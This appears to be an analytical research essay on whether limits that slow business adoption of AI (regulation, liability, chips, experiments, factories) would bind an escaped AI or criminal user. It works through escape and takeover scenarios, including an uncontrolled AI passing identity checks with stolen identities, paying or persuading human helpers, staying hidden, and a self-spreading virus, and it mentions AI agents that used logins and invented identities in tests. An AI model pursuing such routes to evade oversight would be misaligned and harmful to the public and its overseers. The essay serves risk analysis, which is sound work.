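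A lead of a given number of months is a larger capability gap when progress is faster. A four-month lead equals about 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the usual rate and 9 points at double that rate. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Kimi K3, writing that it is fewer months behind than earlier open models were, but "the months are denser now". The leader would also keep its advantage in chips, even if every rival had the same weights.

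The balance between attack and defence also varies by field. Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up both sides about equally in hacking, where most of the work is digital. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. A model that became available to everyone at once would therefore help attackers in biology long before it helped defenders.

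## Which limits on deployment would bind an uncontrolled system?

Rival developers can catch up with a new model within months, but most businesses take much longer to use one well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this delay to keep AI's effects gradual. Their argument applies to an uncontrolled system (an escaped AI or a model in the hands of people who ignore the law) only if the obstacles that slow businesses would also slow that system.

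### How long ordinary adoption takes

Economists measure a technology's "adoption lag", the time between its invention and its arrival in a given country. They estimate the arrival date from the way use grows, since growth is steepest soon after a technology arrives. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and got 41 years. These are some of their averages:

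| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies have generally arrived sooner. If the long-run trend in these data continued to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the typical lag would be about eight years. Solar power and electric cars took far longer than the trend, so a recent invention can still spread slowly if it requires building a lot of equipment. The shortest lags are probably underestimates, because the data end in 2023 and leave out countries that will get the newest technologies later.

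A technology can also take decades to spread after it arrives. American manufacturers first ran machines on electric motors in about 1883. Motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in factories around 1900 and took roughly another two decades to reach 50% (David 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*). Their share was 78% in 1929 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a metal shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shaft, which turned all day even if only one machine was working. Replacing the engine with one electric motor left this arrangement in place. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories.

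David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in electrifying factories to old plants that still worked and were not worth replacing. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914. When manufacturers built new plants in the 1920s, their productivity growth rose from less than 1% a year to more than 5%. An escaped AI has no old factories to replace, so this cause of delay has no close equivalent for it.

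### AI in business in 2026

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the question asked. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a comparison of 16 surveys in which the share using AI at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods and services. It then began asking whether they used it in any part of the business, so its older and newer figures are not comparable.

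In response to a new Census Bureau survey question, between 17% and 20% of American businesses said they used AI from December 2025 to May 2026 (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Larger firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of the same survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. More than half of these firms used it in three or fewer business areas, most often sales.

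The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 small businesses surveyed in August 2026 used AI, but only 15% had fully built it into their main operations. All of the owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most small-business owners.

*Firm Data on AI*, a working paper that the Japanese technology site @IT (2026) summarises, surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% said it had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before the strongest current models came out, so the survey is better evidence of how slowly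 firms change than of what AI can now do for them.

### Rewriting software and driving on freeways

AI has already made some software work much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how he moved his software project, about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The code-hosting company GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), by Engineer's Codex, the AI cost about $120,000.

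AI is unusually well suited to rewriting existing software. The old program shows exactly what the new one should do, mistakes are usually easy to fix before release, and the company needs nobody else's permission. An uncontrolled system with enough chips would also have nearly everything that made these projects fast.

The driverless taxi company Waymo has had to move much more slowly. After years of development, it gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) recounts that it began driving on California freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, and resumed in July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another construction zone. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on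 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

On the day California banned Waymo from its freeways, the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where California has no authority (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It did this despite a good overall record. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (quoted in Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

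Rules explain only part of Waymo's pace. Its cars kept driving into construction zones even after the company tried to fix the problem, and an operator that ignored the ban would have the same faulty software. Waymo is also limited by the size of its fleet. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. With a fleet of that size, half a million rides a week is about 18 per car per day. Waymo can copy its driving software in moments, but it would have to build more cars to give many more rides.

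### Sorting the causes of delay

The Waymo case mixes limits that a company accepts with limits that nobody can avoid. The same distinction applies to the other causes of delay:

| Cause of delay | Would it bind an uncontrolled system? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Hardly | The system does not ask for permission |
| Liability | Hardly | Nobody can sue it |
| Procurement and reorganisation | Hardly | No customer has to adopt it |
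| Trust | Hardly | It can act before anyone trusts it |
| Identity checks | In part | False or stolen identities get past some checks |
| Need for human helpers | In part | It can pay or deceive people, but some will refuse or report it |
| Hardware | Yes | Every running copy needs chips |
| Money | Yes | Chips, materials and helpers cost money |
| Experiments | Yes | Physical and biological processes take time |
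| Factories and hands | Yes | A person or machine has to do the physical work |

Regulation stopped Waymo within days because the company could lose its permit. An escaped AI or a criminal gang would operate without one, but regulation can still reach them indirectly, by requiring banks, cloud companies and laboratories to check their customers. Liability would also work indirectly, since a court can't fine an AI that no one controls but can punish people who help it.

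*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes how businesses that want to use AI are delayed because their data are scattered across dozens of old programs, professional licences restrict who may do certain work, and managers have to redesign jobs and decide who answers for mistakes. An uncontrolled system can avoid most of these delays because it doesn't have to fit into anyone's organisation. Old software might slow down an intruder that doesn't understand it, but it also tends to have more unrepaired flaws to exploit.

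It is harder to say whether trust would limit an uncontrolled system, because trust depends partly on reliability. Tawil points out that if a model is right 99% of the time, people may still have to check all of its work. An attacker can often try again after a failure. If each attempt to break into a different company has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. But some tasks allow no second try. A system with a 99% chance of staying hidden each day has only a 37% chance of staying hidden for 100 days. Unreliability therefore limits long secret operations much more than quick attacks.

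Identity checks stop only some attempts. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with working logins, and an agent in the British government's test invented several identities. In-person checks would be much harder for an AI to pass without a human helper. If several suppliers sell the same thing, a weak check at one can undo strong checks at the others.

Hardware limits an escaped system more than it limits the developer, because the system loses access to most of the developer's chips. Money is a looser limit, since a capable system might earn or steal it, but even unlimited money can't immediately increase the supply of chips.

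The time that experiments take limits how fast even a very intelligent researcher can work. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each of which takes three weeks to run, and people need two weeks to plan each one. The project takes 50 weeks. An AI that planned instantly would finish in 30, and one that also chose its experiments so well that it needed only four would finish in 12. Intelligence can therefore save much of the time, but it can't eliminate the wait unless simulations can replace the experiments.

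Factories take time to build, even if the builder ignores planning law. They are also hard to hide, so a system that tried to build one would be easier for authorities to find and stop. The more physical work a plan requires, the harder it is to keep ignoring the rules. A plan that needs only existing computers largely avoids this problem.

### Could persuasion or payment supply the hands?

An AI without a body could recruit people to do physical work, and recent experiments show that AI can be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

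The donations are the more relevant result because people acted on what the AI told them and gave up some money. But giving to charity is legal, quick and respectable, so the study doesn't show that AI could persuade people to work for weeks on something secret or harmful.

Secret persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This suggests that an uncontrolled system would have trouble influencing people without their noticing, though opinions about economic policy may be a poor guide to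 what people will do for a stranger.

Paying people is probably a more practical way to find helpers. People already collect parcels, plug in equipment and run errands for clients they have never met. An AI could pay for such jobs without explaining their purpose, and the workers would have no reason to think the jobs were against their own interests. The AI would need money and a way to pass identity checks, so this route depends on other limits in the table.

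Recruiting for openly criminal work would be riskier. Suppose an AI asks 100,000 people and one in a thousand agrees. It gains 100 helpers, but if 1% of the other 99,900 report the request, the authorities receive 999 reports. Choosing people more carefully would reduce the number of reports, and some reports would lead to no action. Still, an AI's main advantage as a recruiter is that it can talk to huge numbers of people, and doing so is also the easiest way to attract attention.

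An uncontrolled system could persuade or pay ordinary people to do small jobs fairly soon. It is much less likely to recruit a large, skilled workforce and keep it secret, because experts are scarce, they often understand what their work is for, and many need laboratories or workshops where colleagues can see what they are doing.

### Why a virus can outrun a vaccine

Some things spread without factories or helpers. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which copies itself, and a vaccine, which people have to make and hand out. A rough calculation shows how much this difference matters.

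An infection that doubles every four days would grow from 100 people to about 100 million in 80 days if nothing slowed it. Suppose a vaccine takes 60 days to design, 150 days to test and manufacture, and 100 days to give to everyone. An AI that designed it in one day would cut the total only from 310 days to 251, because most of the delay is physical. The epidemic would still be over long before most people were vaccinated.

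The physical limits also apply to the attacker until the virus is released. To turn a design into a working virus, the attacker has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and get the biology right. Defenders therefore have their best chance of stopping an attack at this stage, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Chan and colleagues worry that models able to help attackers with this work could arrive before adequate safeguards do.

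AI can speed up defence against hacking more easily than some other kinds of defence, but even digital defences often depend on people to act. When the Slammer worm spread in 2003, many system owners had not installed a fix released six months earlier. A hospital today may have to test a security update, get approval and schedule downtime before installing it, while an attacker can use the flaw immediately. In such cases, slow adoption does not protect against an uncontrolled system, and can help it by delaying the defence.

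### What this means for the three views

If AI capability leaps within months, as some people expect, the limits in the table would matter most after the leap. An AI that improves inside a data centre needs chips and time for experiments, but it doesn't need customers, licences or new factories. Slow adoption by businesses is therefore little reason to doubt that such a system could become far more capable. It would still face the physical limits, which are a much better reason to doubt that it could transform industry within days.

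Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains for special materials, and regulation might keep even AI that surpasses people at everything from speeding up technology much. An uncontrolled system could ignore regulation, but experiments and supply chains would still limit it. The main exception is a threat that can copy itself, such as a computer worm or a virus, which can spread widely without a factory to make each copy.

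If AI instead improves quickly but continuously, businesses may have installed far more robots and automated equipment by the time a barrier fails. The physical limits would then be looser, because an escaped system could try to take over machines that people had already built. Adoption figures give a rough idea of how much automated equipment such a system could find, though they don't show how fast it could act. Businesses today use AI mostly for office work, so a system that took over their AI tools would gain access to a lot of data but few machines.

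The argument that AI will spread slowly is strongest for law-abiding users. The history of electric motors and the surveys of 2026 are weak evidence about escaped agents and criminals, because most of the delays they record come from people who chose to wait. A better argument for slow effects would start from the chips, experiments and factories that an uncontrolled system would need.

A government that steals a model falls somewhere between these cases. It can waive its own regulations, and it already has laboratories, factories and a workforce it doesn't need to recruit in secret. Its experiments would take as long as anyone else's, and it might be short of advanced chips. But it could use the model in the physical world much sooner than an escaped AI could.
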